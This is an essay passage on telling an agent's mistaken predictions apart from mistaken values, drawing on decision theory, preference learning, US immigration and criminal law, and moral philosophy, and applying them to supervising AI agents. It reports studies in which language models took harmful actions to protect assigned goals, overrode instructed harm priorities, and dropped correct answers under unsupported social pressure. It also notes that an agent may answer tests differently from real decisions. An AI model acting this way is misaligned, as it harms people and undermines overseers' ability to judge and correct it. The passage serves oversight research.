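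It is less clear how far this would reduce the errors themselves. None of these experiments compared a severity score given in one step with one built from separate estimates. Ames and Fiske's participants overestimated the losses even though they saw them itemized in dollars, were rewarded for accuracy and had a separate place to assign punishment. There is better support for helping people with the later step of turning a judgment into a number. *Guiding Jurors' Damage Award Decisions* concludes that jurors appear to benefit from help translating their general sense of the damages into a figure.

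One possible remedy is to have somebody add up the farmers' costs without knowing that the landowner caused them or why. His intention may be evidence of further damage, which that count would miss, so somebody else should estimate it separately. If there is a 30 percent chance that he will divert the river again and do the same damage, the expected further loss is 0.3 × $2,862, or about $859. Anyone who thinks he is less likely to do it again can then dispute the 30 percent without disputing the estimate of the first summer's loss.

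## Why one underestimate fits both a wrong prediction and a wrong weight

Someone assessing the farmers' losses can write down the chance of further damage and its cost as separate numbers. People and AI agents seldom do this. We usually see only their choices, which depend on both probabilities and values. Two agents can therefore make the same choices even though one is wrong about the facts and the other is wrong about what matters.

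### Two agents that choose alike

Suppose an AI agent is testing the security of a computer system and doesn't know whether the system is a simulation or belongs to a real company. A certain act would help it finish its task if the system is simulated, but would do damage if the system is real. Let $p$ be the probability that the system is real, $g$ the value of the gain and $L$ the badness of the loss. The expected value of the act is

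$$(1-p) \cdot g - p \cdot L$$

As with the storage volume, Agent A is wrong about the facts and Agent B is wrong about the weights. We stipulate that the supervisor's numbers are correct.

| | Probability that the system is real | Gain if simulated | Loss if real | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 5 − 50 = −45 |
| Agent A | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 9 − 10 = −1 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 18 | 20 | 9 − 10 = −1 |

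Both agents expect 10 points of harm where the supervisor expects 50. If all three scored the only alternative at −2, both agents would go ahead and the supervisor would not.

The two agents also agree about every other act, as long as B's values differ from A's in the same way throughout. B counts whatever happens in a simulation 1.8 times as much as A does, and whatever happens in reality a fifth as much. Suppose an act, by A's values, gains 20 in a simulation and loses 50 in reality. A scores it at 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13. For B, the gain is 36 and the loss is 10, so B's score is also 0.5 × 36 − 0.5 × 10 = 13. The supervisor therefore can't tell which agent she has from such choices, however many she watches.

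B's values are strange but consistent. B counts damage to a real company as hardly larger than the gain from succeeding in a simulation. An observer can't dismiss those values just because A's mistake seems more natural.

### What choices determine

The same construction works for any number of possibilities. Decision theorists call these "states of the world". Let $p(s)$ be an agent's probability for state $s$, and $u(s,x)$ the value to it of doing $x$ in that state. Choose any other probabilities $q(s)$ that are zero only where $p(s)$ is zero, and define new values

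$$v(s,x) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)} \cdot u(s,x)$$

Multiplying $v$ by $q$ gives $p \cdot u$ in every state, so the expected value of every act stays the same. Choices therefore fix only the product of probability and value. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler describe the same problem, which is that the probabilities behind a person's choices are no longer unique once the value of an outcome may depend on the event in which it occurs. The states could also be "ten customers lose their records" and "a hundred customers lose their records". An agent that expects too few victims can then make the same choices as one that expects the right number but gives too little weight to the worse outcome.

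The statistician Leonard Savage avoided this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by assuming *state independence*, meaning that an outcome is worth the same in whichever state it occurs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon explain in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that this assumption and Savage's others let us represent a person's choices by beliefs about the world and a separate "taste" for outcomes.

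Someone who accepts Savage's assumption can measure beliefs with bets. The supervisor could offer each agent a token that pays out if the system is simulated, or an identical token that pays out if it is real. A would take the first, because it thinks a simulation is nine times as likely. B would be indifferent if it valued the payout equally in both cases, but it counts everything in a simulation for 1.8 times as much and everything in reality for 0.2 times as much. For a payout that A values at 1, B's scores for the two tokens are 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it also takes the first. A supervisor who relied on the assumption would conclude that B was 90 percent sure of being in a simulation and would try to correct its belief, even though B's actual estimate of 50 percent was already right.

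State independence is often reasonable for small sums of money, but less so for severe harms. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation and who would hardly care about winning $100 if she died. He may prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on a coin toss even if he thinks the chances are equal. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) objects more bluntly that it "makes no sense" to assume, as is usual, that every state has the same possible consequences when someone may die or suffer serious injury.

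Benavoli and colleagues don't impose state independence on their AI assistant, which learns the overall value of each act directly from people's choices without splitting it into beliefs and tastes. This may be enough if the assistant only has to predict which act a person would prefer, but not for a supervisor who wants to know whether to correct an agent's information or its values.

Richard Jeffrey, who wanted scientists to report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses, developed a theory that doesn't require Savage's separation of states from outcomes. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he assigned both a probability and a "desirability" to propositions such as "the system is real and I damage it". The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences fit this theory. Even then, an agent's preferences determine the probabilities uniquely only if the agent's desirabilities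 have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

One person may give a piece of bad news a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of −1, and the good news that would otherwise arrive a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 1. Another gives the bad news 0.25 and −2, and the good news 0.75 and ⅔. For both people, probability times desirability is −0.5 for the bad news and 0.5 for the good news, and they can rank every proposition in the same order. This case allows less freedom than the example with the two agents, because the change in a proposition's probability must depend on its desirability in a fixed way. But someone who thinks a disaster is less likely and also counts it as worse can still be indistinguishable, by their rankings, from someone who does neither.

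### Adding hypothetical probabilities

If an agent's own probabilities are the obstacle, one solution is to replace them with stated ones. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) combines a person's actual preferences with those she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution, and requires the two to be consistent. The hypothetical preferences are evidence about her values, and once her values are known, her actual choices are evidence about her beliefs.

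This would distinguish the two agents. If both accept a 20 percent chance that the system is real, A scores the act at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and B at 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 20 = 10.4. Doing nothing scores 0, so A would refuse and B would go ahead.

According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 method depends on an arbitrary choice of the hypothetical probability, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer about the person's real beliefs. Karni and Schmeidler originally designed a different set of axioms that does guarantee one. In the version presented in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), the person also ranks lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize, such as a 20 percent chance of "the system is real and I damage it". Her two rankings must agree within each state.

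These results rely on the person answering hypothetical questions with the same values she uses in real decisions. An agent that knows it is answering a questionnaire might not, and nobody can tell from its ordinary choices whether it does.

### Agents that may also be irrational

Agents A and B both act sensibly, given their beliefs and values. People often don't, which makes it even harder to infer what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) is an early statement of this problem for AI. It concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program is meant to infer someone's goals from her behaviour.

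Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a *reward function*, which represents her goals, and a *planner*, which turns those goals into actions and includes her biases and the effects of her false beliefs. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, an agent that deletes customers' records may want to delete them and be good at it, or it may want to protect them but plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what it should. Even knowing what the agent would do in every situation wouldn't settle which explanation was right.

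Scientists often use Occam's razor to choose between theories that fit the same data, preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given explanation. Reversing both the goals and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer, so simplicity does little to distinguish an explanation from its opposite. Some useless explanations are also very simple, such as that the person's only goal is to do exactly what she does and that she pursues it perfectly.

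They also argue that a sensible account of a person is more complicated than these useless ones, since it has to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate. This part is a conjecture, and someone might reply that the shortest program for predicting a person could turn out to represent her real goals and habits of thought. Even so, a program could predict her well without having any part labeled "goal" or "mistake".

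Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that programs need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. They compare this to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". People evidently use such assumptions, because they explain each other's behaviour all the time. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained in writing why an agent had taken a particular route to a place to eat. Some thought the agent didn't know that one doughnut shop was open, and others thought it preferred another one. Both kinds of explanation fitted what they had seen.

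Later work has shown that modest assumptions can be enough in some settings. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who compares short sequences of a robot's moves on a grid. She wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly. If she wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, she will prefer the sequence that moves left. A program that assumes her beliefs are correct will infer that she values being on the left.

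Marklund and Van Roy instead give each sequence a score with two parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{rewards during the sequence} + V(\text{last position})$$

Here $V$ is what the person expects to follow from the robot's last position, whether or not she is right. The program learns both parts from her choices. It can attribute her liking for the left edge to $V$ and still treat reaching the treasure as her goal. If two sequences end in the same position, $V$ is the same for both, so her choice between them depends only on what happened along the way.

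They prove that this method recovers the person's goals under two assumptions. A reward function must be able to express her preferences, and her choices between short sequences must match her preferences between the futures she imagines following them. The result shows that a false belief needn't prevent the program from learning a person's goals if she can be shown some of the consequences directly. It doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the program still needs assumptions it couldn't have learned by observation.

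### Asking for the prediction and varying the loss

A supervisor who can question an agent or change its situation has more evidence than its ordinary choices. But some apparently good tests fail to separate Agents A and B:

| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Original act | −1 | −1 |
| The loss is twice as large | −11 | −11 |
| The agent accepts that the chance of reality is 0.2 | −12 | 10.4 |
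| The agent knows that two systems are simulated and one is real, and the act affects all three | −80 | 16 |

The most direct test is to ask for the prediction in units anyone can check. A would put the probability that the system is real at 0.1, and B would put it at 0.5. For the storage volume, the supervisor would ask how many customers would lose their records rather than how severe the loss would be.

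This assumes that the agent acts on the prediction it reports. A language model can produce a plausible number when asked even if no such number influenced its earlier choice. Asking can also change the prediction being measured. An agent that never thought about customers might count them correctly once somebody mentions them, and the supervisor might then wrongly infer that it had known about them all along and hadn't cared. Values can also still influence the answer to an accurate-looking question, as the inflated bills for the farmers' losses showed.

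An agent that behaves the same whether ten or a thousand customers would lose their records may care little about the loss, or it may not expect the loss to happen. Varying the amount of loss may not show which explanation is right. For example, doubling the loss lowers both agents' scores by 10 points, because A multiplies an extra loss of 100 by 0.1 and B multiplies an extra loss of 20 by 0.5.

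To tell a wrong prediction from a wrong weight, the supervisor has to hold the probability fixed while she varies the loss. She also has to choose amounts that could change what the agent does. The storage agent that counted each customer for 0.1 points would ask only if there were more than 500 customers, so a supervisor who tried only smaller numbers would think the number of customers didn't affect its decision.

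### Stating the consequences

In the last row of the table, the supervisor tells the agents which systems are real, so they have no probabilities to estimate and disagree only because their weights differ. If their values add up across systems, A scores the act at 2 × 10 − 100 = −80 and B scores it at 2 × 18 − 20 = 16.

In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) used this approach with language models. They gave ten models 90 moral dilemmas, each with a list of possible actions and the consequences of each action and of doing nothing. In some runs, they also told the model which priorities to follow, such as minimising harm to humans first and to animals second.

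Several dilemmas involved sacrificing one person to save five. When this meant pulling a lever to divert a trolley towards one person, all ten models did so in more than 90 percent of runs. When it meant pushing someone onto the tracks, nine of the ten chose inaction in more than half of the runs, even with instructions that required pushing. The stated numbers of deaths were the same in both cases, so different forecasts of them can't explain the difference. The models seem to have given weight to how the harm came about, or to have learned in training to avoid anything that looks like direct violence.

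A ranking of stated consequences measures weights only if the agent believes those consequences will follow. Liu and Ditto's work suggests that people may doubt the stated consequences of an act they find immoral, and a model trained on human writing might do the same. Agents can also assume consequences that weren't stated. One model, Command-R 7B, was instructed to prioritise avoiding harm to humans over avoiding harm to robots, but in one scenario it pushed a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots. It explained that the robots could help to rescue people in the future. Singh and colleagues consider this a rationalisation, which is plausible, since nothing in their summary of the scenario suggests future rescues. But if the model did expect the robots to save more people later, it followed the instructed weights and made a bad prediction.

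The scoring can mislead too. Singh and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a choice to do nothing, because inaction also has consequences. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 19 percent of the prompts, but those refusals don't establish that it considers five deaths less bad than one, because it may only be avoiding the subject.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tried to measure a model's weights more finely. They used a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and descriptions of 14 goals and 18 harms. The model compared the harms two at a time and indicated which was more severe. It also compared the goals and indicated which would be worse to lose. The researchers then gave each harm $i$ a position $v_i$ on a scale so that

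$$P(i \text{ is judged worse than } j) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_i - v_j)}}$$

Two harms with the same position should each win half of their comparisons, and a harm that is 2 points higher should win about 88 percent. The resulting order matched the model's answers on 98 percent of harm pairs and 99 percent of goal pairs. It broadly ran from short delays to life-threatening injury and 100 deaths.

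The model then had to choose between committing a harm to preserve a goal and refusing, which meant giving up the goal. Jaipersaud and Creager predicted how strongly it would favour the harm by adding a term for the goal's importance and subtracting one for the harm's severity. This explained 56 percent of the variation in conflicts they had not used to fit the prediction. Severity alone explained 30 percent, and importance alone explained 23 percent.

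The model ranked harms very consistently, and the ranking was related to what it chose. This is evidence that an AI's weights can be measured, although the 98 percent agreement doesn't mean that the weights are right. As with the disability weights, two harms are far apart if the answers strongly favour one as the worse, but the distance doesn't establish how many times worse it is. The ranking also leaves 44 percent of the variation unexplained, so an individual harm could easily affect the model's choices differently from what its position suggests.

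Jaipersaud and Creager also found that conduct can change a great deal while the goal and the harm stay the same. They put 94 of the conflicts into fictional scenarios. The model chose the harmful action in 47.8 percent of responses if it described its next step in a sentence, but in 73.8 percent if it had to issue the step as a command to a software tool. In another set of trials, the model worked with a simulated mailbox:

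| What the model had to work out | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing: it saw the relevant messages and a statement that only the harmful action would preserve the goal | 45.3% |
| Which action would preserve the goal | 25.4% |
| Which action would preserve the goal, after finding the relevant messages | 2.8% |

In 84 percent of those last trials, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. It had not resolved the conflict in most cases, so the 2.8 percent alone is weak evidence of great concern about harm. An agent that ranks harms perfectly can still fail to notice one, so a test that states the harms can show how a model weighs them but not whether it would discover them.

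Both studies used open models, which anyone can download, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Neither study tested the strongest models, which may weigh harms differently or be better at recognising a test.

### Correcting the belief

The remaining test is to correct a false belief and see whether the agent behaves differently. This worked for the storage volume, where an accurate list of customers changed only Agent A's decision. With the computer system, the result depends on what the supervisor tells the agents. If she tells both that the system is certainly real, both will refuse to damage it. They will also agree about everything else they might do to it, because B gives every real consequence a fifth of the weight A does and so ranks them in the same order. She learns more by giving both agents good evidence that the system has a 20 percent chance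 of being real, since A then becomes less willing to act and B more willing.

The test assumes that the correction changes the agent's belief and nothing else. But the agent may not have believed the correction if its behaviour stays the same, and it may only be doing what it thinks the supervisor wants if its behaviour changes. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, give good reason to worry about the second possibility. They asked nine language models questions with two possible answers, then repeated the questions with a note claiming, without evidence, that experts or a large majority favoured one of them. With the most strongly worded notes, the models abandoned an average of 31.8 percent of their correct answers to factual questions.

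A supervisor can reduce this problem by showing an agent the customer list instead of just telling it that it is wrong. In a safe test environment, she can also give some copies of the agent an equally confident correction that is false or irrelevant. If all the copies become more cautious, she has learned little about what any of them believed before.

Kim and Flanigan also compared factual with moral questions. On factual questions, more capable models were better at resisting misleading notes. The correlation between capability and giving in was −0.78, where −1 would mean that the most capable models always gave in least. On moral questions, it was +0.03, which is almost zero. This could mean that AI progress makes factual beliefs harder to dislodge without doing the same for values, in which case misweighted values might remain a problem after misjudged stakes become rarer.

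But the comparison is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The "correct" moral answers were labels from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, and Kim and Flanigan say that they don't treat these labels as objective moral truth. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the labels only 50.3 percent of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. Even GPT-4o, which answered 84.7 percent of the factual questions correctly, agreed with only 48.6 percent of the moral labels. So there is little reason to think that a model that abandoned a "correct" moral answer had known it was correct.

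This also affects Kim and Flanigan's main finding, that models followed moral notes about equally often towards the label (36.8 percent) and away from it (37.1 percent). We should expect that result if the labels are unrelated to the models' own views. The measure of capability also favours the factual result, because it was accuracy on the same factual questions, and a model that can already answer a question correctly has a basis for rejecting a false note. However, when seven of the models had been very confident of their first answer, they still followed the notes more often on moral questions (41.2 percent) than on factual ones (19.3 percent), although Kim and Flanigan call this analysis exploratory.

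Despite these doubts, the models often changed their moral answers without being given a reason, and asking them to reason briefly first raised the rate for misleading notes from 37.1 to 50.7 percent. A supervisor who objects to a weight of 0.1 for each customer's records may therefore get the agent to say 1 without changing what it will do next week, when somebody else insists that the records don't matter.

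## When law and ethics treat an underestimate of harm as a mistake of fact

A supervisor who can't tell whether an agent misjudged the stakes or gave them too little weight can keep testing it, but a court has to decide the case in front of it. The result may depend on how the court classifies a judgment of severity. In the United States, appeals courts usually defer to an earlier judge's findings of fact but decide questions of law afresh. An appeals court reviewing a ruling that a harm wasn't severe enough therefore needs to know whether that ruling was a finding of fact or a conclusion of law.

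### Hardship and persecution

Situ Kamu Wilkinson came to the United States from Trinidad and Tobago in 2003 and overstayed his tourist visa. When immigration officers detained him, his son M., an American citizen, was seven and had severe asthma that needed hospital treatment several times a year. An immigration judge may let someone in Wilkinson's position stay if, among other conditions, his removal would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to a close relative who is a citizen or permanent resident. The judge accepted that the asthma was serious and that M. had been struggling without his father, but ruled that the hardship was no greater than families normally suffer when a parent is deported.

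Congress had barred courts from reviewing the facts in such cases but allowed them to review "questions of law". The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024) split the judge's decision accordingly. The seriousness of M.'s illness is a question of fact, which no court may review. Whether the established facts amount to exceptional and extremely unusual hardship is a *mixed question of law and fact*, one about whether facts meet a legal standard. Unlike the mixed claims that philosophers discuss, such a question needn't involve a value judgment. The majority held that courts may review mixed questions but should review this one deferentially because it is mostly factual.

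This division is close to the one between predicted losses and weights, but not identical. The court treated whether M.'s illness was "serious" as a question of fact, though calling it serious evaluates his asthma attacks rather than just counting them. And much of the hardship ruling consisted of predictions, such as whether Wilkinson could support his family from Trinidad and whether M.'s grandmother would keep helping. Even "unusual" is partly statistical, since it compares M. with other children whose parents are deported.

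Justice Alito, dissenting, called the hardship question "overwhelmingly a question of fact". He thought the only legal part was the meaning of everyday words such as "hardship", and that judges must answer the rest from their experience of human nature and family relationships. He is right that no legal principle could determine how bad it is for a sick boy to lose his father. But two judges with the same experience could agree about everything that would happen to M. and still disagree about whether the hardship was exceptional. That disagreement does not clearly fit either of the categories Alito was using, law and fact.

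Two years later, the court considered a case in which nobody disputed the facts. Douglas Humberto Urias-Orellana had fled El Salvador with his wife and child. He testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family, that men had threatened him after each of several moves, and that one of them had assaulted him. To qualify for asylum, he had to show past persecution or a well-founded fear of it. The immigration judge believed him but ruled that he had not suffered persecution. In that part of the United States, death threats count as past persecution only if they are "so menacing as to cause significant actual suffering or harm", and Urias-Orellana had submitted no medical or psychological evaluation. The judge also thought he could avoid the danger by staying away from his home town. SCOTUSblog's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* describes the issue as whether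 appeal courts must defer to the immigration authorities' judgment that the mistreatment was not "severe enough".

In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that an appeal court must accept the immigration authorities' conclusion about persecution unless any reasonable adjudicator would have to conclude the opposite. The statute requires such deference only for "findings of fact", and Justice Jackson agrees in her opinion that persecution is a mixed question of law and fact. Her main reason for deferring on the whole question is that the court had already done so in a 1992 case, and Congress used almost the same words as that decision when it rewrote the law in 1996. She adds that deciding who is a refugee mainly requires finding out what happened to the person. She also sees no conflict with Wilkinson's case, which settled whether courts could review a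 decision, not how strictly.

The court thus deferred to a judgment of severity as it would to a factual finding, without claiming that the judgment was purely factual. One common reason for deferring to a judge who heard a witness is that she could see whether he seemed to be lying, but that reason is weaker when everybody believes him. Jackson replies that believing him is itself a finding of fact, but an appeal court could accept that finding and still judge for itself how severe the threats were. Under the court's approach, two immigration judges could hear identical stories and reach opposite conclusions, and an appeal court would have to uphold both if each was reasonable.

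Valdez's *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens' Access* (2026) reports that before the ruling, six regional appeal courts had decided the question afresh and five had deferred. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) describes the ruling as a forerunner of three decisions in the last full week of the court's term that gave the government more power over immigration enforcement. But the ruling left open whether a death threat must cause significant actual suffering, because Urias-Orellana had not challenged that rule. The government agreed that courts may examine such rules afresh. Much of the weighing of harm happens in setting this rule, because it gives no weight to a threat that a person endures without significant suffering, however likely his attackers are to carry it out.

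### Recklessness

When someone causes harm without intending it, criminal courts have to separate what he predicted from how he weighed it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal laws, a person acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". His disregard must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave.

| Words in the definition | What the jury has to decide | Prediction or weighing? |
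|---|---|---|
| "consciously disregards" | Whether he knew about the risk | Neither: it is a fact about his mind |
| "risk" | What harm could follow, and how likely it was | Prediction |
| "substantial" | Whether the risk was large enough to matter | Both |
| "unjustifiable" | Whether his purpose was worth the risk | Weighing |
| "gross deviation" | How far he fell below an acceptable standard | Weighing |

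"Substantial" belongs in both categories because a 1 percent chance of killing someone may be substantial even if a 1 percent chance of bruising her is not.

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an explanation from the code's 1955 draft. A surgeon may perform an operation that she knows will very probably kill the patient, and she isn't reckless if she reasonably thinks he has no safer chance. She may expect a death just as a murderer does, but her purpose justifies the risk. The jury ultimately has to decide whether to condemn what the person did. The drafters called this test a "value judgment" and admitted that they could not state it without begging the question.

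Suppose two cooks each put ground nuts in a sauce, and each has a guest with a nut allergy who spends the night in hospital. Anton misjudged how much harm the sauce could do, because a waiter had told him that his guest had no allergies. Bruno knew about his guest's allergy and thought she might well end up in hospital, but he gave that harm too little weight because he sincerely believes that a guest's bad night matters less than a good sauce.

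Anton was not reckless, because he knew of no risk to disregard. At most he was negligent, which under the code means that he *should* have been aware of the risk and that missing it was a gross deviation from reasonable care. The Hawaiian commentary calls negligence the least condemnable of the four states of mind that can make someone guilty. Bruno was aware of the risk, and his belief that it was justified doesn't help him. According to the criminal law textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, whether a defendant knew of a risk depends on his own state of mind, but whether the risk was justifiable depends on whether a reasonable person would have taken it. So the jury uses Bruno's own prediction but weighs it as a reasonable person would.

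The code similarly distinguishes ignorance of facts from ignorance of the law. A factual mistake is a defence if the defendant therefore lacked the state of mind the crime requires. Not knowing that something is a crime is normally no defence, though there are exceptions, such as when the law was never published. But this rule doesn't cover moral ignorance, since Bruno may know that the law forbids what he did.

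### Is a wrong weight an excuse?

A court could hardly let each defendant set his own standard for how serious a harm is. But whether Bruno deserves blame is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about it.

Most of them accept that factual ignorance can excuse. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, gives the example of a woman who puts cyanide in a man's coffee because she thinks it is sugar. If she isn't to blame for her mistake, she isn't to blame for poisoning him. The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that moral ignorance can excuse in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) traces the argument to Michael Zimmerman, who published a version in 1997. It goes roughly like this:

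1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. People can't simply choose what to believe, so she is to blame for her ignorance only if she is to blame for something she did or failed to do earlier, such as not asking a question.
3. She was either aware that this earlier failure was wrong or ignorant of it. If she was ignorant, the first two steps apply again.
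4. All blame therefore goes back to some occasion on which she knowingly did wrong.

Rosen applies this to a slaveholder in the ancient world. He may have known exactly how slaves lived, and he may have thought about morality as much as anyone else, but nobody around him suggested that slavery was wrong. Rosen considers him blameless. By the same reasoning, Bruno would be blameless if he had trained in a kitchen where everyone shared his view and he had never come across a reason to doubt it.

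Harman reports several objections. In one, which she credits to Alexander Guerrero, a woman thinks the white powder is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide and puts it in the coffee anyway. She doesn't know that it is cyanide, but nobody would excuse her. So it seems that a false belief may excuse someone but mere uncertainty does not. If Bruno suspects that his guests' health may matter more than his sauces, he is in a similar position. Another objection draws on Michele Moody-Adams, who pointed out that people who profit from a practice may not want to see that it is wrong. The slaveholder, for example, had an obvious interest in never asking whether slavery was wrong.

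Harman, Nomy Arpaly and Brian Weatherson deny that blameless moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing. Harman and Weatherson hold that a person can be to blame if she is aware of the features that make her act wrong, even if she doesn't believe that it is wrong. Bruno knew that his sauce could put a guest in hospital, and on this view we should blame him for not caring enough about that. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he is doing wrong. She thinks Huck deserves praise because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being. If Huck deserves praise despite his false moral belief, it is hard to see why a false moral belief should excuse Bruno.

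Harman also treats moral doubt differently from factual doubt. A cook who sees a 10 percent chance that his guest is allergic has a good reason to leave out the nuts. In *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty* (2015), Harman considers someone who believes an act is morally required but thinks there is a small chance that it is deeply wrong. She argues that if the act is in fact required, the person should do it despite this doubt. Otherwise, she says, holding a false moral view would be an excuse.

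Harman's position is more convincing for Bruno, who hardly cares about his guest, than for someone who cares a great deal and gets a comparison slightly wrong. It would be harsh to call a doctor callous for giving a patient's sight slightly too little weight after agonising over whether to protect it or relieve her pain. Harman acknowledges in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?* (2019) that people who are trying to live morally still go wrong. Elinor Mason (2015) takes a position between Harman's and Rosen's, holding that moral ignorance can be blameworthy if it indicates bad will, but that an unfortunate upbringing can undermine the blame.

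Rosen and Harman can still agree about what kind of error Bruno made, because Rosen only has to claim that the error could be blameless, not that it was factual. Even a blameless Bruno would put nuts in tomorrow's sauce, whereas Anton will stop as soon as somebody corrects the waiter.

### Failing to check

A third cook, Carlo, also sends an allergic guest to hospital, but nobody had told him about her. A list of the guests' allergies hangs by the kitchen door, and he doesn't take the minute he would need to read it. He assumes that she can eat nuts, so he is mistaken about a fact, as Anton was. But Anton had expected no more from a waiter than was reasonable, while Carlo could easily have found out the truth.

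A well-known rule about precautions comes from the sinking of a barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in Manhattan, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in her. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, because her attendant had left 21 hours before she broke loose. In his opinion in the case, Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, said that an owner's duty to prevent such accidents depends on the probability $P$ that the barge will break away, the gravity $L$ of the resulting injury, and the burden $B$ of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for failing to take them if

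$$B < P \times L$$

The right-hand side of the formula is risk in the analysts' sense. Hand put no numbers into it. He said that a barge must not be its attendant's prison, but that it was fair to require someone on board during working hours because wartime traffic had made the harbour so crowded. The barge's owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

For Carlo, the sum is easy. Suppose that one guest in twenty has a nut allergy, that the list is always accurate, and that leaving out the nuts costs nothing. The burden of checking is one minute, and the chance of harm without it is 5 percent. Skipping the list makes sense only if $0.05 \times L$ is less than one minute, which means that

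$$L < \frac{1 \text{ minute}}{0.05} = 20 \text{ minutes}$$

Carlo would have to think that a guest's night in hospital was less bad than losing 20 minutes of his own time. His mistake was factual, but it can be evidence that he gives too little weight to his guests' interests.

Hand's formula was a standard for what the owner should have done, whatever the owner happened to believe. Inferring Carlo's weights requires the numbers that *Carlo* had in mind, and they may differ from the true ones. If we stipulate that a night in hospital is really as bad as losing 600 minutes, there are at least two ways in which he could have talked himself out of checking:

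| | Chance of an allergy | Badness of a night in hospital, in minutes | Expected harm, in minutes | Is a one-minute check worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct numbers | 5% | 600 | 30 | Yes |
| Carlo cares too little | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | No |
| Carlo thinks allergies are rare | 0.1% | 600 | 0.6 | No |

If he thought allergies were rare, his failure to check came from another factual error and says nothing bad about his values.

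He may also have avoided looking because he suspected that the list would force him to leave out the nuts, which he values as much as 30 minutes of his time. Checking takes a minute and has a 5 percent chance of making him give up the nuts. Skipping the check makes sense to him if $0.05 \times (L - 30)$ is less than 1, so $L$ could be anything up to 50 minutes. Under the *Model Penal Code*, when a crime requires knowledge of a fact, being aware of a high probability that the fact exists is enough, unless the person actually believes that it doesn't. This rule limits how far people can protect themselves by not looking, but a 5 percent chance is hardly a high probability.

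Or it may never have occurred to Carlo to look at the list, in which case he didn't weigh a minute against anything. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland 2020) describes two views of such failures. *Volitionists* think people are to blame for their ignorance only if they were aware that they should inform themselves better. *Attributionists* think people are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Rosen's example is a surgeon who gives a patient the wrong type of blood because she forgot to double-check his chart. If she had no reason to expect that she would forget, he thinks she is blameless. Harman replies with the example of a doctor who forgets to check a chart for allergies. This doctor doesn't falsely believe that she may skip the chart, so she lacks the usual excuse of a false belief. Harman doesn't go as far as concluding that the doctor is to blame.

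The code's drafters sometimes allowed punishment for people who never noticed a risk because they thought the threat of punishment gives people an additional motive to take care before they act. If it does, punishment can be useful even when a lapse reveals little about a person's values. Attributionists can point out that people tend to remember what matters to them, and that Carlo might never forget his own daughter's allergy. But tired people forget things they care about deeply, so one missed check is weak evidence of indifference.

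Carlo's behavior on other evenings would be better evidence. Suppose he knows that one guest in twenty has an allergy, but he reads the allergy list only when a restaurant critic has booked. He evidently remembers the list and has time to read it. Critics are no more likely than other guests to be allergic, so he probably minds making a critic ill much more than making another guest ill.

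## How AI researchers separate mistakes from misalignment

Carlo reads the allergy list only when a critic has booked, which suggests that he lacks concern rather than information. When an AI does damage, AI researchers also try to tell which of the two was lacking. They generally call an AI with the wrong aims or values "misaligned", but they disagree about which errors count as misalignment and which are ordinary mistakes.

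### An assistant who is trying to help

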